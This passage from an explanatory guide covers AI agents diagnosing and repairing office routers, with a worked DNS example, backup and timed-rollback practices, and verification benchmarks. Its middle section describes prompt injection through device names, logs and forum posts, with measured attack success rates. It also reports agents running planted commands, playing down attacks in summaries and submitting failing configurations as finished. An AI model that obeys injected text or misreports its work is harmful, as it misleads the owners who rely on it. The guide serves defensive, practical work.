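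The author told the agent to criticise its own diagnosis and explain why other servers with the same setup still worked. The agent wrote a short script that only read version numbers and log lines, and the author ran it on a healthy server, which had an older version of Docker, a newer version of Traefik and no errors. The author took this as confirmation of the diagnosis, but because both versions differed, the comparison couldn't show which one mattered. The error message was stronger evidence.

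The diagnosis was also incomplete. After Claude updated Traefik, a second fault appeared because two programs were in conflict over the same port. rentierdigital blames the same Docker update for this. The whole job, including both repairs, took 25 minutes. The author didn't remember until writing the post that they had restarted the server the day before, which had almost certainly put the update into effect. The first description of the symptom should have mentioned that restart.

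### An invented example: the retired DNS server

In this invented example, an office has 20 devices and a router at 192.168.1.1. The router uses DHCP to assign the devices a DNS server at 192.168.1.53, a small machine that someone retired on Friday. On Monday, websites open only on the Mac laptop running the agent, because its owner once set its DNS server by hand to 1.1.1.1, a public server.

The agent's own browsing therefore proves nothing about the other devices. If the person had only written "the internet is down", the agent could have opened a few pages and reported that the fault had gone. Instead, the person writes that no office PC has been able to open any website since Monday morning, while the laptop can. The agent copies the DHCP and internet settings into a file and runs these tests:

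| Test on the laptop | Result | What it rules out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `ping -c 3 192.168.1.1` | Replies | The laptop can reach the router |
| `ping -c 3 1.1.1.1` | Replies | Rules out a failure of the office's internet connection |
| `dig example.com` | An answer from 1.1.1.1 | Rules out nothing for the PCs, which may use another DNS server |
| `ipconfig getpacket en0` | The router offers 192.168.1.53 as DNS server | The PCs probably use that address |
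| `dig @192.168.1.53 example.com` | No answer | Lookups fail there, for a reason still unknown |
| `arp -n 192.168.1.53` | No hardware address | Probably no machine has that address |
| `dig @192.168.1.1 example.com` | An answer | The router can look up names itself |

The third test, `dig`, looks up a name and prints which server answered. An agent that ignores which server answered will wrongly conclude that DNS is fine. The laptop's manual setting doesn't affect the fourth test, because on a Mac that command prints the values the router offered, including those the laptop doesn't use.

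After the fifth test, two explanations remain. The DNS server may be gone, or it may be running but have lost internet access, perhaps because of a new firewall rule. It could be silent in either case, and a ping wouldn't reliably tell them apart because some machines don't answer pings. The `arp` command lists the hardware addresses of devices the laptop has found on the local network, and a machine that doesn't answer pings normally still gives its hardware address. An empty entry would therefore suggest that the server is gone, but some Wi-Fi networks stop devices from reaching each other, which would also leave the entry empty. So the agent also opens the router's list of connected devices, where 192.168.1.53 last appeared on Friday.

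A third explanation is that a firewall rule blocks the PCs and spares the laptop. No test on the laptop can exclude this, so a person goes to one of the PCs and runs two commands:

```text
nslookup example.com
nslookup example.com 1.1.1.1
```

The first lookup uses the PC's own DNS server and times out, while the second uses a public server and gets an answer. A rule that blocked the PC's lookups would have made both fail.

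The agent then reloads the DHCP page, confirms that the DNS field contains 192.168.1.53, and reports the value with the test results. It can suggest 192.168.1.1 as a replacement because the router answered a lookup. It should also ask whether the old machine held names for office equipment, such as the printer, that the router can't resolve. The agent has not changed any settings so far. Restarting the router, which many people would have tried first, would not have helped because the router would have handed out the same dead address again.

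### How a diagnosis goes wrong

A settings page can be out of date even if it has just loaded. Lists of connected devices often include ones that left hours ago, and a form the agent opened before a colleague changed a setting still shows the old value. Devices also store the results of name lookups for a while, so one PC in the example might still open a site it visited earlier. The agent should reload a page before quoting it and record the time.

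Switches are easy to misread. A tick beside "Disable WPS" means WPS is off. If a switch has no state in the accessibility tree, the agent has to judge it by colour from a screenshot, and grey could mean off or locked. The agent can also read the right field on the wrong page. Many routers have separate DHCP settings for the guest Wi-Fi, and in the example these might contain a working DNS server. The agent can help avoid these mistakes by quoting the page title, label and state, then checking the setting against a test.

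Agents also tend to accept the first plausible cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that inspected one abnormal component of a cloud system, settled on an explanation and stopped before checking others. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), six open models diagnosed simulated cloud failures. They were at least 45% less likely to be right when they fixed on one explanation too early or failed to revise a claim after contrary evidence. The models were fairly small, and a hard case could cause both the fixation and the wrong answer, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a better procedure would help.

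A simple remedy is to ask the agent for evidence against each explanation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on faults in heavy-vehicle software, requires its agents to enter at least one piece of counter-evidence for every hypothesis or state that they found none. In the DNS example, an agent might blame the router's old firmware, and the working lookup through the same router would be the counter-evidence.

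The evidence an agent gathers is useful even when its diagnosis is wrong. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a trial of agents on failed overnight tests at Westermo, which makes industrial network equipment. Engineers there valued the log lines that the agents located, even when they rejected the diagnosis. They found the agents' confidence scores hard to interpret, and plausible but wrong conclusions could mislead them. A good report therefore puts the values and test results before the diagnosis.

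A button labelled "Test" or "Diagnose" can change the device. A ping from the router's own diagnostics page is harmless and often useful. But "Renew" on the internet page may drop the connection, a scan for a better Wi-Fi channel can disconnect people for a few seconds, and a "Repair" wizard may write new settings. A read-only account may not block all of these. The agent should ask before it presses any button whose effect the manual doesn't explain. Even logging in can log the owner out, because some home routers allow only one administrator session.

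### Text that outsiders can write

During a diagnosis, the agent reads a lot of text that neither the owner nor the manufacturer wrote, and any of it can carry a prompt injection. A phone that joins the Wi-Fi usually supplies its own name, which then appears in the router's device list. A page for choosing a Wi-Fi channel may list the names of neighbours' networks. Outsiders can put text in logs through the web addresses they request, the names they look up and the usernames they try (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026, *Poisoning the Watchtower*). In a cloud service, any user whose input causes an error may get text into the log, according to *LogJack* (Shah, 2026). The agent may also read forum posts when it searches the web for an error message.

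The published measurements come from websites and cloud logs, so they are only a rough guide to router pages. They also depend heavily on the attacks chosen. In August 2025, 23.6% of test attacks succeeded against the pilot version of Claude's browser extension, and 11.2% succeeded after Anthropic added safeguards. Willison called the second figure "a catastrophic failure rate". For a small set of attacks that used places a person would hardly look at, such as hidden form fields and tab titles, Anthropic reported that the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

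Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". By November 2025, it had measured a success rate of about 1% for these attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, which it said "still represents meaningful risk". In August 2026, it published results from a harder test that used attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to break a system. Of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5, 16.7% succeeded, with the best safeguards from the previous November in place. Against the newer Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded without added safeguards and none succeeded with them. The rate for Fable 5 with safeguards was 0.3%.

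Apart from the models themselves, two safeguards account for most of the latest improvement. Probes scan each page for likely injections and warn the model, and the classifier from auto mode checks each action. In the extension's side panel, the automated check can use the latest screenshot, not just an element reference. Anthropic may keep a copy of that screenshot, which is another reason to avoid pages that display passwords.

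Outside researchers have found both better and worse results. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried 140 handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none succeeded. But when the same models worked as coding agents and the attack was in a skill file, an add-on like *ez-unifi*, the most effective method worked every time on Sonnet 4.6 and 79% of the time on GPT-5.4. An agent that repairs a router uses both a browser and a shell, so someone should read such an add-on before loading it.

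*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with injections from real websites. Unmodified, these succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker rewrote each injection after every failure, for up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and as much as 95% for other models. Attacks that tried to change something, rather than distort an answer, succeeded less often against the two stronger models, at 8% and 29%. The researchers appear to have run the models without the safeguards of the finished products, which would help explain the gap from Anthropic's figures. An attacker who puts an injection in a phone's name, for a router owner's agent to read, would rarely get 64 attempts with feedback, but could practise on their own agent.

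Agents that read logs have similar weaknesses. Shah gave eight models cloud logs with planted commands and told them they could investigate and fix problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86% of trials. When the models were also told to report their findings and not carry out fixes, seven of the eight ran planted commands in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. Some models ran risky commands even on logs without an attack, but none did under the same instruction. An agent can evidently mistake an old note about a past repair for something it should do now.

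Filtering the text beforehand works less reliably. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. The best general model that Chen and colleagues tested with instructions to look for attacks raised a false alarm on about 14% of harmless pages, while a small purpose-built detector did so on 1% to 7%. Models also sometimes follow attacks they can recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in a separate test. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a more hopeful result, in which a filter that takes account of the data's structure blocked planted monitoring data without hurting the agents' normal performance.

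No combination of these defences is complete, and OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). For a repair, the most dependable protections are a read-only account, an instruction to report without fixing, and a person's approval for every change, much as Shah recommends. None of these requires anyone to recognise the attack. Searching the web in a separate session with no access to the router also helps, because a malicious forum page then can't reach the settings.

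A read-only agent can still return a false diagnosis. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, which they limited to reading security logs and writing about them. Injections succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without defences and 11.8% with the strongest one. Summarising was the most vulnerable task, because the model often left out or played down the attack it was supposed to report. The agent should therefore quote the line or field behind each claim, and the person should check the original. In the DNS example, the replacement address needs the most care, since a malicious DNS server could send the whole office to fake websites. If that address came from a log line or a forum post, the person should not use it until they have confirmed it with the internet provider or the manufacturer.

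## Making the change so that it can be undone

Once the agent has found the faulty setting, correcting it usually takes a few seconds of typing. Most of the work goes into making sure that someone can reverse the change, even if the agent has lost its connection to the router by then. The steps, in order, are:

1. Export a backup of the device's settings and test that the device will accept it.
2. Write down the setting's exact old and new values.
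3. Have a person confirm both.
4. Change that one setting.
5. Apply the change, with a timed rollback running if the device has one.
6. Test the result, then confirm the change or go back to the old settings.
7. Save the settings so that they survive a restart.

Network engineers have worked in nearly this order for years. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, lists the stages in a draft of NETCONF, a protocol that lets programs configure network devices. The program locks the configuration, copies it, loads and validates the new settings, applies and tests them, makes them permanent and releases the lock. The lock keeps anyone else from changing the device. Home routers rarely have such a lock, so the person should ask colleagues to leave the router alone until the job is done.

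### The backup

Most routers can export their settings to a file from the admin interface. The person should save this file on the laptop, with the date and firmware version in its name. A copy in a cloud folder can't be reached when the office is offline, and a factory reset can erase a copy that exists only on the router. In the PocketOS incident, described later, the backups were lost along with the data.

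Exports are often incomplete. The router maker MikroTik offers a binary backup that copies the whole configuration and a text export that leaves out user passwords, certificates and SSH keys. The text export also hides other sensitive values by default. It is still useful because a person can read it and compare it with a later one. MikroTik suggests importing the text export on the same software version that produced it.

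The only full test of a backup is to restore it, ideally on a spare router of the same model, but few small offices have one. The alternative is to restore it on the live router outside working hours, with someone standing next to it, since this normally restarts the device. If neither is practical, someone can at least check that the file isn't empty and, if it is text, that it contains the value about to be changed. MikroTik has a `dry-run` option that simulates an import, but this only helps find syntax errors. If the backup hasn't been restored, the notes for the job should describe it as untested.

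Restoring a backup also discards every other change made since the export. If only one setting is wrong, re-entering the old value is quicker and safer. Some equipment helps by keeping a history. MikroTik's routers record each action together with the command that would reverse it, even if someone made the change by clicking. Juniper's network equipment keeps up to 49 earlier configurations, according to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*.

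### Agreeing on one change

In the DNS example, the router was still giving the office PCs the address of a retired DNS server. Before changing anything, the agent would put a note like this in the conversation:

```text
Device:     office router, 192.168.1.1
Page:       DHCP server (main network, not guest)
Setting:    DNS server
Old value:  192.168.1.53
New value:  192.168.1.1
To undo:    enter the old value and click Apply
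Backup:     router-monday.cfg, on the laptop, untested
```

The person checks the note against the page and approves or corrects it. Simplify Networks' *Smarter WiFi AI Agent*, a browser extension for setting up home routers, has a similar step. Its maker says the user reviews and confirms the Wi-Fi name, password and band before the extension applies anything. The extension had seven users in June 2026, so it illustrates the design but is not evidence of how well it works.

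After typing the new value, the agent should reread the whole form before it clicks Apply. The button often sends every field on the page, including ones the agent never touched, and the browser may have filled one of them with a stored password. Applying a change can also activate other people's unfinished edits. On Juniper's equipment, for example, one user's commit activates all users' edits unless they are working in private copies. If the agent finds a difference that isn't in the note, it should stop and ask.

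Making one change at a time makes it clear which change had which effect, but some settings need to change together. A new router address usually needs a matching range of DHCP addresses, and applying only one of them could cut everyone off. The device should apply both at once if it can. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) describes a working copy of the configuration for this purpose. The program edits the copy, and if the device can't apply all of it, the running configuration must stay as it was. If a router keeps the two fields on separate pages, the agent should work out what the network will look like after the first Save alone.

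### When a change blocks its own repair

A change to a router can cut off the laptop's access to the admin page, the agent's connection to its model, or both. If the office loses only its internet connection, a person can still undo the change by hand through the admin page, but the agent cannot act until it reconnects to its model. If the admin page is unreachable too, neither the person nor the agent can undo the change from the laptop, and a script that the agent left running there would also fail.

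A cloud agent is in a worse position because it may reach the router through the internet connection it is changing. A wrong value can then cut the agent off and prevent it from correcting the mistake. A model running on the laptop would still be available, but it couldn't reach the router either. The router itself or a person on site must therefore be able to undo the change.

At least one report describes a coding agent getting stuck this way. SynapseAI's *Session appears stuck when bash command disrupts network connectivity* summarises a GitHub issue filed against Claude Code. The suggested remedy is for the model to warn the user before it runs a command that could disrupt the network, and ideally for the software to detect the lost connection and report it. The summary attributes the apparent hang to a retry loop but omits the command, the device and how the session ended. The case is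 therefore weak evidence, though it is consistent with Claude Code's reliance on a remote model.

If a session freezes, Anthropic recommends pressing Ctrl+C and, if that fails, closing the terminal and running `claude --resume` in the same folder. This brings back the conversation, which may end before the router's response to the last click. SynapseAI's *Streaming Resilience*, another summary of a Claude Code issue, describes users telling the resumed agent where it had stopped and hoping it wouldn't assume the work was finished. After resuming, the agent should read the setting again before doing anything else.

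Even a brief network interruption can cut off an agent. In *Agent cannot reconnect when internet switches*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent changed Wi-Fi networks during a job, and the agent couldn't reconnect even after the user cancelled and told it to continue. The reply acknowledged a known gap in how the program handles network switches. The user said other command-line agents didn't have this problem. A repair that changes the Wi-Fi name or the router's address forces the laptop to make the same kind of switch.

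A phone hotspot can keep the agent connected to its model if the laptop connects to the router by cable and to the phone by Wi-Fi. The person should set this up before the change. But the laptop may then send its test pings through the phone, so a reply from an outside address would not show whether the office's connection works.

The best-documented case of a change that blocked its own repair involved no AI agent. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook, someone issued a command to assess spare capacity on the backbone network that connects the company's data centers, and it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that checked such commands, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021).

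The failure then spread to DNS. Facebook's DNS servers were designed so that, if they lost contact with the data centers, they would withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them. Engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the normal network or the separate emergency network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they would have used to investigate.

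Facebook had to send engineers to the sites, and its own security measures slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). The engineers also had to restore services gradually, since a sudden rise in power use could have caused new failures.

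A failed change to an office router is a much smaller problem, but its owner can be unable to fix it for similar reasons. The password may be in an online password manager and the recovery instructions on the manufacturer's website. Both should be on paper or on the laptop before the change, along with the backup. Someone also needs a key to the router cupboard.

### Timed rollback

A timed rollback runs on the device itself, so it works without a connection to the agent or a person. The defaults below come from Enns, Juniper, MikroTik, Keenetic's *Fail-safe configuration mode*, and the commit history of OpenWrt's *luci/modules/luci-base/root/etc/config, branch master*. Keenetic makes home routers, and OpenWrt is a free operating system for routers.

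| System | Default time | What keeps the change | What restores the old settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETCONF confirmed commit | 600 seconds | A second, ordinary commit | No second commit in time, a restart or, usually, the end of the session |
| Junos `commit confirmed` | 10 minutes | `commit` or `commit check` | No confirmation in time |
| MikroTik Safe Mode | About 9 minutes to notice a dropped connection | Leaving Safe Mode normally | The session ends abnormally |
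| OpenWrt web interface | 90 seconds since February 2020; 30 before | The open settings page reaches the router | The page can't reach the router in time |
| Keenetic fail-safe mode | 3 minutes, once someone turns it on | Clicking Save on the countdown prompt | All management sessions lose their connection |

NETCONF's confirmed commit feature undoes a change unless it is confirmed in time, by default within ten minutes. The feature is optional, so not every device that supports NETCONF has it. The device also undoes the change if the session that made it ends before confirmation, which causes trouble when the change itself ends the session, as a new router address would. An agent can avoid this by attaching a token to the change, which lets any session that presents the token confirm it. The agent should save the token to a file in case it has to restart. It can also cancel the change without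 waiting for the time to run out.

On Junos, the operating system of Juniper's equipment, `commit check` normally only checks the configuration for errors, but during the waiting period it also confirms the change. An agent that runs it as a precaution could therefore make an untested change permanent. The agent can run `show system commit` to see how much time is left.

In Safe Mode, MikroTik's router keeps new settings for as long as the session stays connected, even if they work badly, and sets no deadline for a person to act. Safe Mode also covers changes from other sessions, so undoing the agent's edits can undo a colleague's too. The router's history holds about 100 actions. If there are more, the router leaves Safe Mode and undoes none of them automatically, so it is best to make changes in small steps. On the command line, leaving with Ctrl+D undoes the changes and leaving with `/quit`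 keeps them.

Since 2018, OpenWrt has undone a settings change if the browser doesn't confirm it. After a click on "Save & Apply", the router applies the settings while the page repeatedly tries to send a confirmation, with no action needed from the agent or its model. In *Which daemon will do auto-rollback?*, a user clicked the button and closed the browser, and the router went back to the old settings about 90 seconds later. An agent that closes the tab too early could lose a good change the same way.

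The same user also saw the page report that the router had applied the changes, but the router still reverted them about 90 seconds later. This stopped when the user switched to OpenWrt's standard web server. The agent should therefore reload the page after the waiting period, even if it has already seen a success message.

Keenetic has a mode that restarts the router with its stored settings if a change cuts off everyone managing it. The mode is off by default, and without it the Save button stores changes immediately. Keenetic's phone app counts as a management session, so a phone that is still connected could prevent the restart while the laptop is locked out. The owner should therefore close the app before making the change. The command line allows waiting times from one minute to one day.

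KpuCko, in *Wondering how hard it can be to implement such a logic*, prefers Juniper's method to MikroTik's, which makes sense for repairs by an agent. Requiring explicit confirmation gives the person time to test the office's printers and phones, and the old settings return if the tests fail or nobody runs them. With the other methods, a working connection to the router is enough to keep the change.

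The safeguard may not work, so it is worth testing first. *Winbox Safe mode* describes a user who turned on Safe Mode in MikroTik's desktop program, disabled the Wi-Fi they were using and waited about 15 minutes. The Wi-Fi stayed off until they connected a cable. That was on an old version, RouterOS 6.35, and the result may not apply to current ones. A person can test theirs by turning on Safe Mode, changing a harmless comment, unplugging the laptop for ten minutes and then seeing whether the change was undone.

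Pulling the router's power plug doesn't reliably undo a change. NETCONF requires a device to restore the old configuration if it restarts while a change is waiting to be confirmed, but a MikroTik user in *Safe Mode Powercycle* reported that Safe Mode changes survived a power cut.

### Timing a change to the router's own address

In this invented case, the office router's address must change from 192.168.1.1 to 192.168.50.1 because a supplier's VPN uses the old range. The agent runs on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. The waiting period begins when the agent clicks Apply, and the change must be confirmed at the router's new address.

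| Seconds after the click | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The router applies the new address and the Wi-Fi drops |
| 10–30 | The laptop rejoins the Wi-Fi and gets an address in the new range |
| 30–45 | The agent checks the laptop's address |
| 45–60 | The agent opens 192.168.50.1 |
| 60–75 | The agent reads the page and confirms the change |

The total is 10 + 20 + (3 × 15) = 75 seconds. With a 30-second window, the router reverts just as the laptop comes back online, before the agent has completed a step. The change was correct, but the laptop now has an address in a range that the router no longer uses. An agent that doesn't allow for this could mistake the address mismatch for a new fault. With a 90-second window, the agent confirms the change 15 seconds before the router would revert it.

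Further delays can easily use up those 15 seconds. The browser's login cookie belongs to 192.168.1.1, so the new address will probably show a login page, where Claude Code waits for the person to log in. The browser tool may also ask for permission to use the new site. If these two steps take 20 seconds together, the total is 95 seconds and the router reverts the change. The agent's connection to its model may also need time to recover.

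Reports from OpenWrt users suggest that the invented times are realistic. In *Disabling auto-rollback*, one user unplugs the network cable and plugs it back in to get a new address, with the router's new address already typed into another tab. This sometimes takes about 24 seconds, leaving six seconds of the 30-second window. In *Luci*, changes to Wi-Fi settings often failed because the Wi-Fi wasn't back within 30 seconds.

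A confirmation window of three to five minutes would suit an agent better, but a bad change would also last that long before the router reversed it. On OpenWrt, the setting is in `/etc/config/luci`, and someone should change it beforehand as a separate step. A person can also confirm the change instead of the agent, using a second device with the new address ready.

If time runs out, OpenWrt restores the old configuration and shows a message like the one in *Can not change the IP address of the LAN interface*. For anyone sure of the change, the message suggests "an unchecked configuration apply", which applies the same change again without a rollback. A person should make that choice, and only with someone at the router, though an agent might take it for the obvious next step. The message shows only that the router received no confirmation in time, not whether the new address was wrong.

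The rollback can also fail. One user in *Auto rollback* changed a router's address several times and found that the message sometimes did not appear. When that happened, the router stayed unreachable until the user switched it off and on.

### Devices without a timed rollback

Many home routers and some business firewalls have no timed rollback. Users of pfSense, a free firewall program, have asked for it on the maker's forum. In *New Feature- Saving configuration temporary for sometime*, one user proposes that an administrator save the change, apply it, then press a button within a set number of minutes to confirm that everything works.

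A scheduled restart can serve the same purpose if the device keeps its running and saved configurations apart. KpuCko describes this method for Cisco equipment. The person schedules a restart, and the agent changes only the running configuration. If the change locks everyone out, the device restarts with its old settings. If the change works, someone cancels the restart and saves the configuration. A restart won't undo the change on a typical home router, because the Save button has already stored it.

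Otherwise, undoing the change depends on a person at the router with a cable and a note of the old value. They should test the cable connection before the agent clicks Apply. If the change affects the Wi-Fi, the laptop should be connected by cable from the start. It also helps to add the new means of access before removing the old one. For example, when replacing the firewall rule that permits access to the admin page, the agent can add the new rule, let the person check that it works, and only then delete the old one.

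If the cable doesn't help, the device may have a recovery mode. To enter OpenWrt's, someone has to press a button during a short window while the router starts. Nyman (2024) extended this window in *base-files* from two seconds to four because people had trouble noticing the blinking light in time. An agent can explain the procedure beforehand, but someone in the room has to carry it out.

The last resort is a factory reset followed by restoring the backup. If nobody can get to the router, the agent should not make any change that could affect the management path until someone is there.

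### What a rollback misses

A rollback triggered only by a lost connection to the device won't undo a change that breaks something else. Suppose the agent in the DNS example types 192.168.1.11 instead of 192.168.1.1, and no machine has that address. The admin page still opens, because the laptop reaches it by IP address and needs no DNS. OpenWrt's page would confirm the change within seconds, and neither Safe Mode nor Keenetic's fail-safe mode would undo it. The office PCs would still be unable to open websites.

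A ten-minute confirmed commit gives people a chance to notice a fault if they test before confirming, but ten minutes can be too short. A PC may keep using the old DNS server address until it renews its DHCP lease, which can take hours, so a faulty change may look harmless until long after the deadline. The person should keep the note of the old value at least until the lease renews.

Some effects remain after the settings are back to normal. If a wrong firewall rule exposes a file server to the internet for ten minutes, removing the rule doesn't recover anything that someone copied in that time. A restart ends phone calls and may interrupt a payment. Other actions change more than the configuration, or destroy the information that an undo would need:

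| Action | What can undo it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one value | Entering the old value | Nobody wrote it down |
| Deleting a firewall rule | Creating it again | It ends up in the wrong place in the list |
| Changing the Wi-Fi password | Entering the old one | Devices that already have the new one drop off |
| Updating firmware | Installing the old version, if the maker allows it | The old version may reject the new settings file |
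| Factory reset | Setting up the router again and restoring the backup | The backup lacks passwords or certificates |
| Deleting data in a cloud service | A separate copy of the data | The copy was in the same account |

The label on a button or command doesn't always make its effect clear. In NETCONF, deleting the saved startup configuration resets the device to its factory defaults, but an agent might think it was only deleting an old file. MikroTik routers save a backup before a factory reset unless someone turns that off, so a mistaken reset is easier to repair. But the reset also removes the old login, and depending on the model, the new password may be on a sticker on the router.

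## Checking that the repair worked and broke nothing else

A fault can continue even when the right value is in the right field. Checking a repair means answering four questions, because a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. The last question is whether everything that worked before the repair still works. Anything that now fails is a regression.

| Question | How to answer it | What the answer can miss |
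|---|---|---|
| Does the page show the new value? | Reload the page and read the field again | The device stored the value but hasn't applied it |
| Does the device use it? | Look at what the device does, such as the settings it hands out | Other devices still hold the old value |
| Is the symptom gone for the people affected? | Repeat the failed task on one of their devices | A second fault affects someone else |
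| Does everything that worked before still work? | Run a list of tests written before the change | Anything that isn't on the list |

With a timed rollback, the quick tests come before anyone confirms the change.

### The end of the DNS repair

In the invented office, the person approves the change at 10:00 on Monday, and the agent replaces 192.168.1.53 with 192.168.1.1 in the router's DHCP settings. It reloads the page and finds the new value.

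To see whether the router uses the value, the person switches the Mac laptop's Wi-Fi off and on. The laptop requests its settings from the router again, and `ipconfig getpacket en0` now prints 192.168.1.1. If the laptop hadn't reconnected, the command would have printed the old address from the router's previous reply.

The office PCs still can't open any websites. DHCP leases in this office last 24 hours, and a device normally renews its lease halfway through, after 12 hours. It doesn't receive the address of a new DNS server until then. A PC that renewed just before 10:00 will therefore keep using the dead server until almost 22:00. Most of the PCs are close to this worst case, because a PC usually requests its settings again when it starts. Those switched on at 8:30 will renew at 20:30, when everyone has gone home.

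A correct repair can therefore look like a failed one for a whole working day. An agent that tested one of these PCs might put the old value back or start changing firewall rules. On Windows, `ipconfig /all` helps tell the two apart because it lists the PC's DNS servers and when the PC obtained its lease. If the lease is older than the change, the PC hasn't yet received the new DNS server's address. If the lease is newer and the PC still has 192.168.1.53, the repair is wrong, perhaps because the agent edited the guest network's settings.

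The person goes to one of the PCs and runs three commands:

```text
ipconfig /renew
ipconfig /all
nslookup example.com
```

Renewing the lease may need administrator rights, but restarting the PC has the same effect. The lookup now gets an answer from 192.168.1.1. The person also opens a website in the browser, since that is what their colleagues couldn't do. The other PCs need a restart or a renewal. Restarting the router is a less reliable shortcut, because a PC that connects through a separate switch may not detect that the router went offline. A day before a planned change, the owner can shorten the lease to one hour. Every device that is switched on should then pick up the new value within about 30 minutes of the change.

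That leaves the search for regressions. Each line of the list is a specification, a checkable statement of what the network must do:

| Specification | Last week | Monday, before the change | Monday, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office PC can open example.com | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| An office PC can print | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| An office PC can open the printer's page by name | Holds | Fails | Fails |
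| A phone on the guest Wi-Fi can open example.com | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A phone on the guest Wi-Fi can't reach the file server | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The printer's name was stored on the retired machine, and the router has no record of it. The repair is therefore incomplete, although this isn't a regression, since the name had already stopped working. An agent that compared the network only with its state on Monday morning would miss the problem. The last line is easy to forget because nobody complains when a forbidden connection starts to work.

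Some regressions appear late, so the list is worth running again the next day. For example, if the click on Apply also removed the printer's reserved address, the printer would keep working for now but might get a different address after its next restart.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The agent's closing message summarizes its own transcript, so if the agent misread a page, the summary repeats the mistake. The agent also chose its own tests, probably based on the same diagnosis that led it to make the change.

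*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents submit configurations that don't work. Its 480 configuration tasks ran on emulated networks, where the manufacturers' router software runs on virtual machines. An agent had 20 turns in which it could read and change the configuration, run diagnostic commands and wait for the network to settle, and it was supposed to submit when it had finished. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

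The best agent used DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning turned off, and its networks passed every test in 85.2% of the tasks. It submitted a failing network in 3.3% of tasks, or about one submission in 23. With reasoning turned on, the same model submitted a failing network in 9.8% of tasks and submitted without having tried to change anything in another 7.9%, so about one submission in five was wrong. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes sent several actions at once, got an error because the interface allows only one, and gave up. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, submitted slightly more failing networks than working ones with reasoning on.

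Agents also fail to recognise when a repair has worked. The best agent submitted a working network in only 73.1% of tasks. In roughly another 12%, the network already passed every test, but the agent ran out of turns without submitting it. On a live router, such an agent might keep changing settings that are already correct.

A device can accept a change that doesn't work as intended, as happened in one successful run. The agent had to control which path traffic took between four routers, with different rules for three ranges of addresses. It added a rule for one range to a router's port, then a rule for another range to the same port. The router accepted both commands, but the second rule replaced the first. The agent noticed only because it waited 30 seconds, looked up the routes and found traffic still on the old path. For the agents using DeepSeek models, checks of this kind made up between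 52% and 59% of actions, not counting the times they read the configuration.

In a failed run, an agent ignored the addresses in the task and used its own addressing scheme. The configuration was internally consistent, so tests the agent wrote for its own addresses might well have passed. Even the hidden tests check for unwanted behavior only where the task explicitly forbids it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pass them all and still have a side effect, such as a broken connection elsewhere.

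A check is independent only if a mistake that spoils the repair cannot also spoil the test. In a small office, this means a person writes the specifications and expected results before the change, and someone checks the devices that had the problem against them afterwards. The person who reported the fault should confirm that it has gone.

If nobody can do this, the next best choice is a new agent session with a read-only account. It should get the list of tests but not the repairing agent's report, and it should quote the output of each test. Asking it whether anything is still wrong would be a mistake, because the agents that Tseng and colleagues tested often named a fault in a healthy network. If the repairing agent misread a switch, a new session with the same model may also misread it, but a test on an affected PC avoids this problem.

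### How a verifier predicts the effect of a change

On a large network, nobody can test every connection by hand, but engineers can use a network verifier, a program that works out from the configuration files where traffic would go. Most of the research on repairs by language models depends on Batfish, a free verifier.

Batfish reads every router's configuration and the links between routers, then simulates how they advertise reachable destinations to each other. The simulation produces a forwarding table for each router, which lists the next hop for each range of addresses. For any destination, the tables form a graph that Batfish can follow from each starting point.

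Suppose router A sends traffic for the file server to router B, B sends it to router C, and the file server is connected to C. The specification "A can reach the file server" holds. If an agent's edit removes B's route to the file server, the path ends at B and the specification no longer holds. The agent can detect this without touching a live router.

Batfish's results depend on how accurately it models the network. Verifiers don't cover every protocol, and they sometimes model complicated behavior wrongly. A simulation of the settled state also misses intermittent faults and slow connections. If it covers only the case where every link works, it won't show that an edit has removed a backup route, which matters when a cable fails.

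A forwarding check would also have missed the dead DNS server on the office network. The router could still deliver traffic to the range that contains 192.168.1.53, and its configuration doesn't show that someone had unplugged the machine at that address. Batfish is also designed for the configuration languages of business equipment, so it usually can't use a home router's backup file. A repair to a home router therefore has to be checked with the list of tests instead of a verifier, and those tests can be run only after the change is live.

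### Measured repairs: Cornetto

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) used Batfish to score repairs by nine models. Its benchmark, Cornetto, from ETH Zürich, has 231 scenarios on networks of 20 to 754 nodes. The network layouts are real, but the researchers generated the configurations because companies keep theirs secret.

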